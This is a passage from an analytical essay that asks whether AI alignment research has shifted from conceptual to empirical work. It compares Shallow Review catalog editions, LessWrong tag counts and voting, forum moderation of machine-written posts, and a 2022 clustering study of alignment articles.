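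Under the widest definition, the shares of agendas and outputs more than double, and the share of people roughly quadruples. The last three rows slightly understate the number of people because the Debate entry has no FTE estimate. Most of the increase in outputs comes from the Multi-agent first section, whose six agendas have almost as many outputs as Theory's nine. Conceptual work therefore makes up either a twelfth or nearly a fifth of the review, depending largely on how one classifies Multi-agent first.

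The widest count overstates that section because it includes "Tools for aligning multiple AIs", which the compilers label engineering and behavioral. Its outputs include methods for testing groups of language models. Without it, the total is 18 agendas and 134 outputs, or 17% of all outputs.

Even "Theory for aligning multiple AIs" is more theoretical in its aims than in its outputs. Judging by their titles, at least four of its twelve outputs report experiments with language models, including one on whether communication helps the models cooperate. The Debate list also mixes methods, including both a new protocol for debates between AIs and a test of whether debate helps people judge controversial claims.

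Even the widest count leaves out the essays in the empirical sections. For each 10% of the 626 outputs outside the 19 agendas that is conceptual, the conceptual share of all outputs would rise by about 8 percentage points. Counting by agenda can give only a rough range for that share, plausibly 8% to 20%, perhaps a little more. A firm figure would require reading and labeling each output. On any of these definitions, most of the work the review lists is empirical.

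### How much the FTE estimates can support

The estimates are good enough for comparing research areas of very different size. Fewer people work on behavior alignment theory than on red-teaming, whether the theory group has two people or nine. Agent foundations has no estimate, but even assigning it 20 people, which would be generous by the standards of the section, would raise the upper bound on Theory's share only from 4.3% to 5.4%.

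The headcount estimates are too coarse for comparing small agendas. Six of the eight Theory estimates are "1–10", so those six agendas can't be ranked by size. The ranges for Theory (14–73) and Multi-agent first (40–65) overlap, so it is also unclear which has more people. In 2024, Altair corrected a 1–10 estimate to 2. If that is typical, Theory's true total is nearer the bottom of its range than the top.

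The estimate for Safety by construction is 12 to 115 FTEs, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from "Guaranteed-Safe AI", which the compilers put at 10 to 100. That one guess affects the wider count of conceptual researchers more than all of Theory does.

Some of the larger estimates also look doubtful. The 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimates 30 to 60 FTEs for "Pragmatic interpretability", an agenda with three listed outputs. The entry for "Other interpretability" gives the same estimate and names the same ten people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Someone probably copied these details from one entry to the other. The estimate for "Mild optimisation", on AI systems that aim for good enough results instead of the best possible ones, is 10 to 50 FTEs. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote three of its four outputs.

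The same people can appear under several agendas, so the total of 1,642 to 3,372 FTEs is not an estimate of the field's size. Double counting is probably worse in the big empirical sections, where the same names recur across many entries, so Theory's real share of people may be somewhat higher than 1%.

The ranges are least useful for measuring change. The number of people working on theory could rise from 14 to 73, or fall by as much, without changing the estimates in a later edition.

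## Do successive catalogs show theory giving way to experiment?

The headcount ranges are too wide to show whether theory is shrinking, so the evidence has to come from the lists. Theory's share of the entries in the shallow review's main topic sections fell from 37% in 2023 (18 of 49) to 30% in 2024 (14 of 46) and 12% in 2025 (9 of 74). Tracing the individual entries gives a much weaker result, because the compilers moved several of them to other sections and divided empirical work more finely in 2025. Only a few agendas clearly went from theory to experiment.

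### The categories side by side

| Edition | Top-level categories | Place of theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None by topic; 24 rows, mostly organizations and individuals | A separate table calls 3 of 12 groups "mostly conceptual" |
| 2023 | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Make AI solve it; Theory; Labs with miscellaneous efforts | 18 of 49 entries |
| 2024 | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Safety by design; Make AI solve it; Theory; Miscellaneous | 14 of 46 entries |
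| 2025 | Labs; Black-box safety; White-box safety; Safety by construction; Make AI solve it; Theory; Multi-agent first; Evals | 9 of 74 entries |

An entry here is anything with its own summary. The counts exclude the sections on companies and miscellaneous groups because those groups mix methods.

The 2022 catalog is the hardest to compare with the others. Larsen and Lifland listed groups, then placed half of them on a scale from conceptual ("thinking about how to align powerful AI") to applied (experimenting with AI systems). They put MIRI, the independent researcher John Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) at the conceptual end, and six organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, at the applied end. By their rough estimates, the three conceptual groups had about 16 people and the six applied ones about 110. Those figures include non-research staff, and the scale omits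 some theoretical groups, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which then worked mainly on game theory. Even so, applied researchers clearly outnumbered conceptual ones by 2022.

Most of the shift people describe therefore probably happened before this series of catalogs began. adamShimi thought applied research had already overtaken conceptual research in 2021. The later editions can show whether the shift continued but not how it started.

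In the 2023 edition, Gavin Leech described the work under the heading "Theory" as figuring out what the field needs to figure out, and added, "This used to be all we could do." The 2024 edition kept the description but dropped the remark.

### Where the theory entries went

By 2025, the 18 theory entries of 2023 had met quite different fates:

| Position in 2025 | Entries in the 2023 Theory section |
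|---|---|
| Own entry under Theory | The learning-theoretic agenda; behavior alignment theory; natural abstractions; ARC's theory work, now called "Heuristic explanations" |
| Part of another Theory entry | Understanding optimization |
| Moved to another section | Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems (two plans for AI with formal safety proofs); hierarchical agency (agents made up of smaller agents); the game theory of two groups, FOCAL and the Center on Long-Term Risk |
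| Listed as active but without public output | Cognitive emulation, the company Conjecture's plan for AI that reasons as people do |
| No entry; related work scattered | Shard theory; causal foundations |
| Missing without explanation | QACI (having an AI work out its own formal objective); boundaries (formalizing the separation between an agent and its surroundings); a formal account of disempowerment; performative prediction (forecasts that influence what they predict); a small group studying idealized goal-directed reasoning |

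The five missing entries are more than a quarter of the 2023 section, but Leech estimated that they had only about nine full-time equivalents among them. Three of the five were already missing by 2024. The work may have ended, or the compilers may have lost track of it.

Some of the apparent decline in theory comes from five agendas moving to different sections, which doesn't show a shift to experiment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* combines the two proof-based plans in one entry under "Control the thing", and by 2025 that entry was under "Safety by construction". The game theory work moved from "Theory" to the new section "Multi-agent first".

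Applying the older category boundaries to the 2025 list partly undoes this change. Returning the entry on formal safety proofs and the two multi-agent entries closest to those in the old Theory section gives 12 theory agendas out of 74, or 16%. The 2024 Theory section also included "pluralistic alignment", on representing many people's values, so there is a case for returning all six multi-agent entries, which gives 16 of 74, or 22%. Theory's share still falls well below 37%, but the number of theory entries drops only from 18 to between 12 and 16.

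The rest of the fall in share comes mostly from growth in the other sections, which went from 31 entries in 2023 to about 60 in 2025 on the same boundaries. Some of this growth is real, but some comes from dividing the work into finer entries. Leech's single 2023 entry on capability evaluations explicitly grouped several teams, including one studying situational awareness (for example, whether a model knows it is being tested). The 2025 edition has separate entries for situational awareness, autonomy, scheming and several other kinds of test.

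Some theory work moved the other way, into broader entries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes its agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than before, meaning that it grouped work less by its leading figures. Alex Altair, for example, appeared under "Understanding optimisation" in 2023 and led a separately listed group of five in 2024. In 2025 all five are among the eight people named under "Agent foundations", alongside Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI. If three theorists have separate entries one year and share one the next, the catalog loses two theory entries even though all three continue the same work.

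Counting by approach label would exaggerate the decline even more. In 2024, eight of the 14 theory entries were labeled "maths/philosophy", alone or with another label, but in 2025 only three of nine were. Part of the change is relabeling. The compilers labeled Altair's group "maths/philosophy" in 2024, but labeled agent foundations "cognitive" a year later.

The compilers' headcounts can't show whether theory gave way to experiment. Their 2023 estimates for theory total about 70 full-time equivalents, but two entries have no estimate. Their 2025 estimates for roughly the same areas total between 40 and 240.

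### Links are no better

Counting links instead of agendas has a different problem, because the total depends on how widely the compilers searched. Most of the increase from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025 probably came from the wider search, since the compilers estimated that the field itself grew by only around 20%.

That search probably added more empirical than conceptual work. The 2024 team had already collected every Alignment Forum post, so much of what was left to find was on arXiv or in individual researchers' publication lists, where experimental papers are more common. Expanding the search to those sources would lower theory's share of the links even if the field's mix of theory and experiment stayed the same.

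The number of theory outputs nevertheless rose. The 2024 Theory section lists at least 36, about 12% of that year's links, and the 2025 section lists 65, or 8%. Adding the multi-agent section, to match the older boundary more closely, brings the 2025 figure to 127, or 16%. Some of those 127 report experiments, so 16% overstates the share of conceptual work. Theory's share of outputs fell or rose between 2024 and 2025 depending on which boundary is used, so these totals can't establish a trend over so short a period.

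### Eight agendas, edition by edition

Single agendas are easier to follow than sections, because their names, people and outputs can be matched from year to year.

| Agenda | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Part of DeepMind's work | On the inactive list as renamed, but also in live entries | Live, as DeepMind's work | Own entry | Continued |
| Iterated amplification | Part of OpenAI's plan | Inactive list, as renamed | Brief note on a descendant | No entry | Absorbed |
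| Impact measures | Absent | Inactive list, as renamed | Absent | No entry | Ended as a separate agenda |
| Logical inductors | Absent | Inactive list | Absent | Absent | Ended |
| Natural abstractions | Part of John Wentworth's work | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Continued |
| Agent foundations | Part of MIRI's work | Related entries only | MIRI's team inactive, Altair's group live | Own entry | Continued after its main team ended |
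| Shard theory | Own row | Own entry | Own entry, for its "descendents" | No entry | Absorbed |
| Interpretability | Spread over several organizations | 6 entries | 7 entries | 14 entries | Continued and divided |

Debate seems to have continued under another name after it was listed as dead. *Appendices to the live agendas* (2023), a companion post to that year's review, puts debate in its "Graveyard" of ideas that seemed to be dead, with a note that people now called it "Critiques and ERO". ERO is externalized reasoning oversight, in which a model reasons in plain language so that an overseer can check it. Two years later, debate had its own entry again, with six outputs.

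Work on debate never stopped. The main 2023 review describes a collaboration between Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0" and lists a new paper on whether debate helps people supervise unreliable experts. Its entry for DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team includes a three-part explanation of how the work would reduce risk, which reappears almost word for word in the 2025 entry headed "Debate". The compilers first filed the work under the team's name and later under the idea's name, so anyone coding the editions by heading would wrongly record that it ended and then resumed.

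Iterated amplification, in which each new model learns from a person assisted by the last one, stopped being a separate agenda. The 2023 graveyard lists its successors as critiques and recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people judge a stronger AI's work. Leech added that recursive reward modeling was "supposedly not dead", because OpenAI meant to build it. By 2025 neither scheme had an entry, but several agendas about using AI to supervise AI had the same aim. "Absorbed" is the fairest description of what happened, although it is hard to say how much of the original reasoning survived.

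Impact measures are penalties for an AI that changes the world more than its task requires. According to the graveyard, they became "power aversion", which discourages models from gaining more power than they need. The same post lists the state of power-aversion research at the Center for AI Safety as unknown, so that work may not have been active either. No later edition has an entry for either idea. The graveyard lists no successor for logical inductors, a mathematical treatment of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

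MIRI dropped its work on agent foundations, but at least some of the researchers continued it, which shows why it matters whether a catalog tracks teams or ideas. The 2024 graveyard includes MIRI's agent foundations team, with a note that some members were continuing elsewhere. In the 2025 catalog, the subject has its own entry with ten outputs. That entry lists Demski, one of the two researchers Larsen and Lifland had associated with agent foundations at MIRI, who also has a separate entry for tiling agents.

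Shard theory shows the clearest move from theory to experiment. It drew on how people come to have values, and it treats an agent's values as many separate influences that training has reinforced. Larsen and Lifland classed its team as mixed in 2022. In 2023 Leech praised its "really solid empirical stuff" but kept it under Theory, and the 2024 compilers called it "more of an empirical ML agenda". One of its 2024 outputs was gradient routing, a training method that confines particular knowledge to chosen parts of a network. The 2025 catalog lists gradient routing under the removal of unwanted capabilities and has no entry for shard theory.

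The Center on Long-Term Risk may be a second case of theory giving way to experiment. The 2024 edition named five of its researchers and labeled their work maths/philosophy. In the 2025 edition, two of them, Mia Taylor and Maxime Riché, appear as authors under emergent misalignment and model personas, both mainly empirical topics. A third, Caspar Oesterheld, is still listed under game theory. Two or three names are too few to show that the whole group changed direction.

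Causal foundations, which uses causal models to study what agents have an incentive to do, also lost its entry, but not all of its work became empirical. One of its researchers, Tom Everitt, led a 2025 evaluation of how goal-directed language models are. Another, Ryan Carey, has a paper on incentives listed under AI control. The rest of that section is empirical, but Carey's paper is still theory, judging by its title.

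ARC's work instead split into separate theoretical and empirical branches. In 2022 ARC was trying to solve "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it really believes. The theoretical branch continues in the 2025 entry on heuristic explanations, with an estimated 1 to 10 full-time equivalents. The empirical branch, "Extracting latent knowledge", is larger, with an estimated 20 to 40. Its researchers try to read beliefs from the internals of real models. Paul Christiano, who led the original research at ARC, is among the people named there.

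Natural abstractions moved, if anything, from experiment toward theory. The hypothesis is that many different minds will form similar concepts because the world lends itself to them. In 2023 the stated plan was to build tools to check the hypothesis and "run the experiments". In 2025 it was to develop a theory of how minds learn concepts and translate between them. The difference may come from who wrote the summaries, but it doesn't suggest that a theoretical agenda became empirical.

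Interpretability was already empirical in 2022, when Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood Research were all working on it. Its growth to 14 entries lowers theory's share even if no theorist switched to experiment. Across these histories, growth in work that was always empirical explains more of the change than switches from theory to experiment do.

### Had the agendas "changed completely"?

Leech wrote in 2023 that when he entered the field, people warned him it was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it had no agreed framework. He thought they were right because "the live agendas have changed completely" in the five years since. He gave no list from 2018 for comparison, so the claim is one informed participant's recollection.

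The 2023 catalog includes agendas that date from 2018 or earlier, so "completely" is too strong if it means that nothing from 2018 was left. Debate began in 2018 and was still active in 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016, built its approach on AI systems that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from them, and Leech noted that the center was "still looking at reward learning". These agendas had, however, changed a good deal in method.

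In a footnote that also weakens the claim, Leech made an exception for anything viewed so broadly that it becomes "vague stuff". His example was ontology identification, the problem of finding out how an AI represents the world, which was one of the headings in his own Theory section. Named projects are replaced much more often than the problems they address, so the answer depends on how broadly one defines an agenda.

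In the same footnote, Leech wondered whether there would be total turnover again by 2028 and guessed that "a couple" of agendas would last. After two years, ten of the 18 theory entries were still recognizable among the 2025 entries, and five were missing altogether. If entries kept dropping out at the same rate, between four and eight of the 18 would remain in 2028. This is a rough projection from a small sample, but it suggests more continuity than Leech expected.

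Even complete turnover of agendas wouldn't show that theory had given way to experiment, because a field could replace every agenda and keep the same proportions of conceptual and empirical work.

### What the graveyards leave out

The lists of inactive agendas ought to help, since they record what a list of live work leaves out. But each edition's graveyard contains a different kind of thing:

- The 2023 list has 17 items, nearly all of them ideas or research projects.
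- The 2024 list has five items, mostly organizations and teams.
- The 2025 list has two: half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and "Science of Evals".

The 2023 list of dead agendas is the most useful, but its entries are also the least clearly dead. More than half come with a note on where the work went or why it isn't really dead. "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, is listed on the grounds that almost everything about language models now falls under it. The list also includes quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. Yet the broader agenda of "mild optimisation" was listed as active in the same year's review.

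In 2024 the compilers recorded when researchers changed workplaces as well as when work ended. They put David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge in the graveyard but included a live entry for Krueger's work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The list also names 14 people under "Old-school OpenAI", and at least five of them appear in the 2025 edition in connection with safety research elsewhere. One of the five, Jacob Hilton, works on heuristic explanations.

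None of the 17 items from 2023 appears in the 2024 or 2025 list, so the lists of inactive agendas don't form a cumulative record. They also omit recent losses, such as QACI and boundaries, which both had theory entries in 2024 but are among neither the live nor the inactive agendas of 2025. The 2025 compilers say that they "track things which didn't pan out", but they list only two, which is far too few for a field with more than 70 live agendas.

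This is survivorship bias, and it probably makes the field's past look more empirical than it was and the move toward experiments look smaller. On a rough classification, about 12 of the 17 items in the 2023 graveyard began as argument or mathematics, including logical inductors, quantilizers and iterated amplification. Someone who reconstructed the field of 2018 by picking out the agendas in the 2025 edition that already existed then would find debate and interpretability but miss most of those 12.

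Comparing the Theory sections year by year produces the opposite error, because changes in the categories make recent theory look scarcer than it is. The two errors affect different comparisons, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. For the years before 2022, Larks's donor guides are better evidence than any later catalog, because Larks wrote them while the work was going on.

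## What do post counts and tags show?

Post counts avoid some of the catalogs' problems because each post keeps its original date and nobody reorganizes the archive each December. The published counts show that AI became the dominant topic on LessWrong in 2022. They don't show whether alignment research became more empirical, because LessWrong's tags describe a post's subject, not its method. Users also added many of the tags years after the posts appeared.

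### How a post reaches each forum

On LessWrong, moderators review a new user's first submission. Once they have approved the user, later posts normally go live without review.

According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the site by August 2021. The site had far fewer members than that, so most contributors probably arrived by promotion from LessWrong.

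An administrator once explained that in practice only eight people could promote a non-member's post and other members could only suggest one, although the operators described promotion as something any member could do. Two of the eight were Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both known for theoretical work at MIRI.

Becoming a member of the Alignment Forum was even harder. In a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student who worked on interpretability described applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. A moderator eventually suggested posting on LessWrong and waiting for promotion. The student's co-author was already a member, so they used his account. A count of members would therefore miss the student, even though a count of posts would include the pair's work.

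An administrator explained under the same post that the team invites people in occasional rounds and doesn't answer applications. Another moderator recalled approving three or four people from a backlog before a blogging day at a MIRI summer program. That moderator usually admitted people who had written good comments on LessWrong, attended the right event, or had a name the moderator recognized from alignment work. The forum's mix of methods thus depended partly on whose work a few people already knew, though one interpretability researcher's unanswered application doesn't show that the moderators preferred theory.

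### Who applies the tags

LessWrong has a handful of broad "core tags" and hundreds of narrower ones. *The Core Tags* (Ruby, 2020) introduced the first six, and the plan was for moderators to decide which of them applied to each post. The AI tag was then called "AI Alignment", but the team later shortened the name and by 2023 defined the tag as covering anything about AI and machine learning, including governance and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. If moderators applied the tag more freely after the renaming, that would explain some of the growth in its post count.

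Any user can create a narrower tag or apply one to any post. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, applying a tag counts as a vote that the tag is relevant, and the post keeps the tag while its vote total is above zero. Users with more karma have stronger votes, so one long-standing user can remove a tag that several newcomers supported. The team can also overrule the voters or split a tag in two.

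The team wants each tag to work as a curated reading list, so it asks users to leave out posts that are poor or only touch on the subject, and almost never to tag event announcements. A narrow tag's post count is therefore closer to the number of posts someone thought worth finding again than to the number written on the subject. The team also warns that many users choose tags by name without reading the description, which can make a tag drift from its intended meaning.

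LessWrong was about eleven years old when the core tags arrived, so volunteers had to label much of the archive after the fact. LessWrong's *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* encouraged users to look for tags with surprisingly few posts and add the missing posts. *PSA: Tagging is Awesome* recommended searching the site for a new tag's name and tagging all the relevant results. That method works well for posts that use the current term but can easily miss older posts that discussed the idea before it had that name.

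For example, an editor added "Agent Foundations" to LessWrong's tag index in a batch of Christmas edits. The batch was probably from 2022, because it also included shard theory and several organizations that were new that year. The mathematical work the tag describes already had its own forum in about 2015, so a chart of tagged posts by year would partly show how thoroughly volunteers had searched for posts from the years in between.

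In January 2023, LessWrong's *LW Filter Tags* announced that a language model would start applying core tags through an account named TagWrong, mainly so that new posts would be tagged sooner. The LessWrong team held off on extending this to most other tags because it had too little reliable training data. If an old post lacks a tag, someone may have decided that the tag didn't apply, or nobody may have checked, and the database doesn't show which.

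### How votes add up

Karma depends on the voter as well as the number of votes. According to a table by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, an ordinary upvote is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a "strong" vote by holding the button down, and its value rises much faster:

| Voter's own karma | Value of a strong vote |
|---:|---:|
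| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

A strong vote from someone with 25,000 karma counts as much as ordinary votes from ten newcomers. People earn karma when others upvote what they write, so writers who were popular years ago have more influence over current scores. If readers came to prefer experiments, scores would probably reflect the change after a delay.

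The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score for its own members. Anyone comparing posts by karma has to state which score they used.

### The jump in 2022

The only published trend based on tags comes from LessWrong's team. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) charted monthly posts under six core tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. The chart included every post with zero karma or more.

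During 2021, none of the six topics accounted for more than 30% of posts. The chart gives counts as well as shares, and the number of AI posts rose sharply from April 2022 while the other topics stayed roughly constant. AI's share therefore didn't rise only because people wrote less about other things. The post also reports that AI's share was even higher with a stricter karma cutoff, which selects better-received posts, but it gives no figures for this.

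The post's author suggested several causes. In April, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post whose title announced a new MIRI strategy of "Death With Dignity", and he later published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Two impressive AI systems, PaLM and DALL-E 2, came out around the same time. Many people became alarmed and wrote up their thoughts. Training programs such as SERI MATS were also starting to produce full-time alignment researchers.

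These causes would affect the mix of methods differently. Alarmed readers working out what they think will mostly write arguments, many of which won't be research. People in a training program could produce either proofs or experiments. The chart combines all of these posts in one line.

Posts also overlap in content. One reader complained in the comments that they had largely stopped reading the AI posts because most LessWrong posts don't cite related work, which makes it hard to tell new ideas from rediscovered ones. A count of posts therefore overstates the number of distinct contributions, perhaps most of all in months when many newcomers start writing.

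The team responded to the surge in AI posts by changing the default feed, which from January 2023 ranked posts on rationality and world modeling as if they had ten more karma. This didn't change their recorded scores directly, but posts that more people see tend to collect more votes. Anyone repeating the 2022 analysis on later years with a high karma cutoff would probably find a slightly smaller share of AI posts than under the old feed.

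### Why the AI tag can't measure method

When the team set up the core tags, it collected sample posts for each one in *Core tag examples temporary*. Judging by their titles, few if any of the 15 AI examples report an experiment that the poster ran, and several aren't research at all. The examples include "Embedded Agency", a conceptual post about agents that are part of the world they reason about; a post on an AI system beating people at Atari games; several posts on timelines; an interview-style news piece about a neuroscientist's predictions; Larks's 2019 charity comparison; and an announcement called "What I'll be doing at MIRI".

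The number of AI posts could double because experimenters started writing up their results, because theorists became more productive, or because many people were arguing about a new chatbot. Measuring the mix of research methods would require excluding posts that aren't research and then classifying the rest.

Narrower tags are of limited help because they also describe subjects. The debate tag covers both the original proposal and later tests with real models. Interpretability is mostly an experimental subject, but people write essays about it too. In 2026 Neel Nanda, who wrote the 2021 overview and had become a prominent interpretability researcher, listed four of his own popular posts in a discussion of writing with AI. All four are about interpretability, but judging by their titles, they offer a vision for the field, career advice and arguments about what researchers should work on rather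 than experimental results.

### The totals in 2026

Nobody seems to have published monthly or yearly post counts for 2025 or 2026. The newest figures are running totals for each tag since LessWrong began. On 22 August 2026, the site's tag index listed 20,017 posts under AI, about two and a half times the 8,043 under World Modeling, the next largest core tag. Rationality, the site's original subject, had 5,966.

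By then, Site Meta, a tag for posts about the site itself, had been added to the six core tags in the 2022 chart. The totals for all seven add up to 46,716. A post can have more than one core tag, so the number of different posts must be lower, and AI's share of them must be at least 43%. That figure covers the whole archive, including the years when AI was a smaller topic, so AI's share of recent posts is probably higher.

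These are some of the narrower tags:

| Tag | Posts, all years |
|---|---:|
| Interpretability | 1,493 |
| AI Governance | 1,132 |
| AI Control | 771 |
| Decision Theory | 590 |
| AI Evaluations | 444 |
| Agent Foundations | 345 |
| Debate | 150 |
| Natural Abstraction | 115 |
| Logical Induction | 48 |
| Emergent Misalignment | 14 |
| Prosaic Alignment | 7 |

Interpretability has more than four times as many posts as Agent Foundations. In the 2025 shallow review, the gap in outputs was about twenty to one. The gap might be smaller on the forum because it includes older posts, because theorists are more willing to post there, or because some experimental work is never posted there. The choice of tags could also explain the difference. Agent Foundations has 19% of the labels if only these two tags are counted. Adding Decision Theory raises the theoretical share to between 28% and 39%, depending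 on how many posts have both theoretical tags. But many Decision Theory posts are about rational choice in general and have little to do with aligning AI.

Running totals also can't fall, so they can't show when interest in a topic declines. According to the catalogs, logical induction ended as a separate agenda years ago, yet it has more than three times as many posts as emergent misalignment, a topic that took off in 2025. The prosaic alignment tag has only seven posts, even though the 2023 shallow review gave that agenda a very large headcount. People who do that kind of work either publish elsewhere or tag their posts as something else.

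One could save copies of the index on different dates and subtract one from the other, but the difference would mix new posts with newly tagged old ones, so it would be a poor substitute for counting posts by date.

### Two readers, one list

In a LessWrong discussion about how much the site covers AI governance, one reader pasted a list of posts under the AI tag into a spreadsheet and marked which were substantially about governance. A second reader looked at the same list and got very different results:

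| | Clear cases | Including doubtful cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader | 34% | 46% |
| Second reader | 12% | 15% |

The percentages imply a list of about 33 posts, so the first reader found around eleven clear cases and the second found four. Leaving out the post that started the discussion lowered the second reader's range to 9% to 13%.

The two readers had used different rules. The second went by titles alone, while the first counted any post relevant to AI policy, even if it was mainly about something else. For instance, the second reader had marked a regular roundup of AI news by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz only as a "maybe", but the first insisted that it belonged on the list because those roundups almost always discuss policy at length. The first reader said one other post was unambiguous and conceded that the rest were harder calls.

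The list is so short that chance would also make either figure only a rough estimate for the whole site. But chance doesn't explain why the two readers disagreed, since both looked at the same posts.

Sorting posts into conceptual and empirical work is probably at least as hard. A title often gives the subject but not the method, and a long post may include an argument followed by a small experiment. If one person labeled the posts from 2020 and another labeled those from 2025, differences in their labeling habits alone could make a category's measured share triple or fall by two-thirds.

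The usual remedy is for at least two people to label a sample separately, using written definitions, and report how often they agree. Nobody seems to have done this for conceptual and empirical posts on these forums. Grouping posts automatically by their text avoids disputes between labelers, but someone still has to decide what the groups mean.

### The annual review

LessWrong also has a slower way of judging posts. Each December, users start nominating, reviewing and voting on posts from the previous calendar year, so every post is about one to two years old when the process ends. The delay gives users time to see whether an idea is useful or wrong. The LessWrong team has published some of the winning posts as books.

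The review's results could be good evidence of what the site's users value, but they can't show how much of each kind of work there was. Only a limited number of posts can finish near the top, however many were written that year. If, for example, ten of the top 50 posts were conceptual alignment research, conceptual work would have 20% of the places whether researchers had written 30 such posts or 300.

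Hindsight may also affect the two kinds of research differently. An experiment on a language model can look dated once the model is obsolete, while a useful concept may stay in circulation for years. But a later experiment can make an argument look mistaken. The voters are also users of a general forum, and many of them came for essays on rationality, so a share of all winning posts is weak evidence about alignment unless the alignment posts are counted separately.

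Even the number of reviews is hard to interpret. The 2026 tag index has 6 posts under "2023 Longform Reviews" and 112 under "2024 Longform Reviews". Users may have written far more long reviews for the later year, but a change in how people used the tag could also explain the increase.

Work can also stay highly regarded after the field has changed. In 2021 the Alignment Forum's operators recommended four introductory series to newcomers, all mainly conceptual, beginning with "Embedded Agency". Readers later pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, which was by then a major part of the field. One reader who had followed the list found "Embedded Agency" a confusing place to start. A member of the forum's team agreed that the list needed updating.

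### Posts written by language models

Since 2025, a rise in submissions about chatbots has made post counts harder to interpret. That year, LessWrong moderator Raemon reported in a running thread, *Raemon's Shortform*, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about having awakened some hidden process in a chatbot. Most of the text looked machine-written. A colleague's table put the average closer to eight a day, up from less than one. Another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such posts, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

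Moderators reject most of these posts and keep the rejected ones on a separate public page, so those probably don't count toward the tag totals. But even a small accepted share would be large compared with the narrower tags. Eight posts a day is about 2,900 a year. If moderators accepted one in twenty, that would add about 146 posts a year, more than the Natural Abstraction tag has ever collected.

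Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakenings and more that looked like research. These posts typically described months of machine-learning experiments done with a chatbot, often using interpretability terms, without explaining why the results should matter. Moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate. Moderation mistakes affect the mix of methods on the forum because they let in spurious empirical posts and keep out real ones, often by newcomers.

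LessWrong's 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could use AI help if they added significant value, avoided typical chatbot style, and vouched for everything in the text. As a rough guide, the team told them to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Moderators enforced the policy fairly consistently on new users and, by their own account, "very inconsistently on existing users".

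LessWrong updated its rules in 2026 to require authors to use labeled blocks for text that a model wrote or substantially revised. The team also extended its automatic rejection of suspected machine-written posts to established users and announced that it would lower the score needed to trigger a rejection. A later fall in post counts could therefore come from stricter screening, much as the Alignment Forum's 2021 change to submissions could have produced a rise.

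Honest use of AI also changes the counts. Nanda said he often dictates a rough draft, has a model clean it up in his own style, and edits the result. The moderators said the four posts he had listed were fine, and their detector scored each one zero. If methods like this let established researchers write more, the number of posts per researcher will rise, and a post from 2026 will represent less work than one from 2019.

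The 2026 rules cover prose but not most other uses of AI. Code is exempt, and authors may use facts and arguments developed with a model's help if they write the text themselves. A researcher who has an AI system program an experiment and then writes up the results by hand does not have to label anything. Writing is usually a much larger part of the work for a conceptual post, so the rules may hold back conceptual posts more than empirical ones. That would raise the empirical share of recent posts even if researchers' interests stayed the same.

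## What did analyzing the texts themselves find?

Text analysis can sort thousands of articles of any date by the same procedure because it uses their wording, whereas LessWrong's tags depend on what volunteers chose to label. In the main historical study of this kind, from June 2022, Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment research appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied research mostly on arXiv. Their data also showed a sharp fall in papers after 2019 that turned out not to be real.

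### From articles to clusters

On 21 March 2022, Kirchner and colleagues copied 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, leaving out event announcements. They combined these with 707 alignment papers from arXiv, so about three-quarters of the combined set were forum posts. They started with the papers in an existing bibliography and added others from a newsletter, their own searches and two other lists. One of those lists was Larks's 2021 donor guide, so the collection of papers is not fully independent of the catalogs.

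The team then used SPECTER, a language model made for scientific papers, to turn each article's title and abstract into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

They grouped the vectors with a standard method called k-means. The program starts with a chosen number of provisional centers and assigns each article to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its articles and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A separate program, UMAP, reduced each vector from 768 numbers to two so that the team could plot the articles on a map. The grouping itself used the full vectors.

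With k-means, researchers must choose the number of groups themselves. The team tried different numbers and measured how far the articles lay from their group's center. That distance keeps shrinking as groups are added, so the usual approach is to stop where another group would reduce it only a little. The team chose five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

The team also named the clusters by hand, looking at who had written the most in each cluster, giving it a provisional label, and checking that label against the cluster's most common words. The cluster sizes below are the team's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

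| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share of all articles | Most that the top five authors could account for |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alignment | AI systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | 567 | 17.7% | 163 (29%) |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 30.9% | 444 (45%) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 18.5% | 75 (13%) |
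| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12.0% | 70 (18%) |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it | 670 | 20.9% | 165 (25%) |
| **Total** | | **3,201** | **100%** | |

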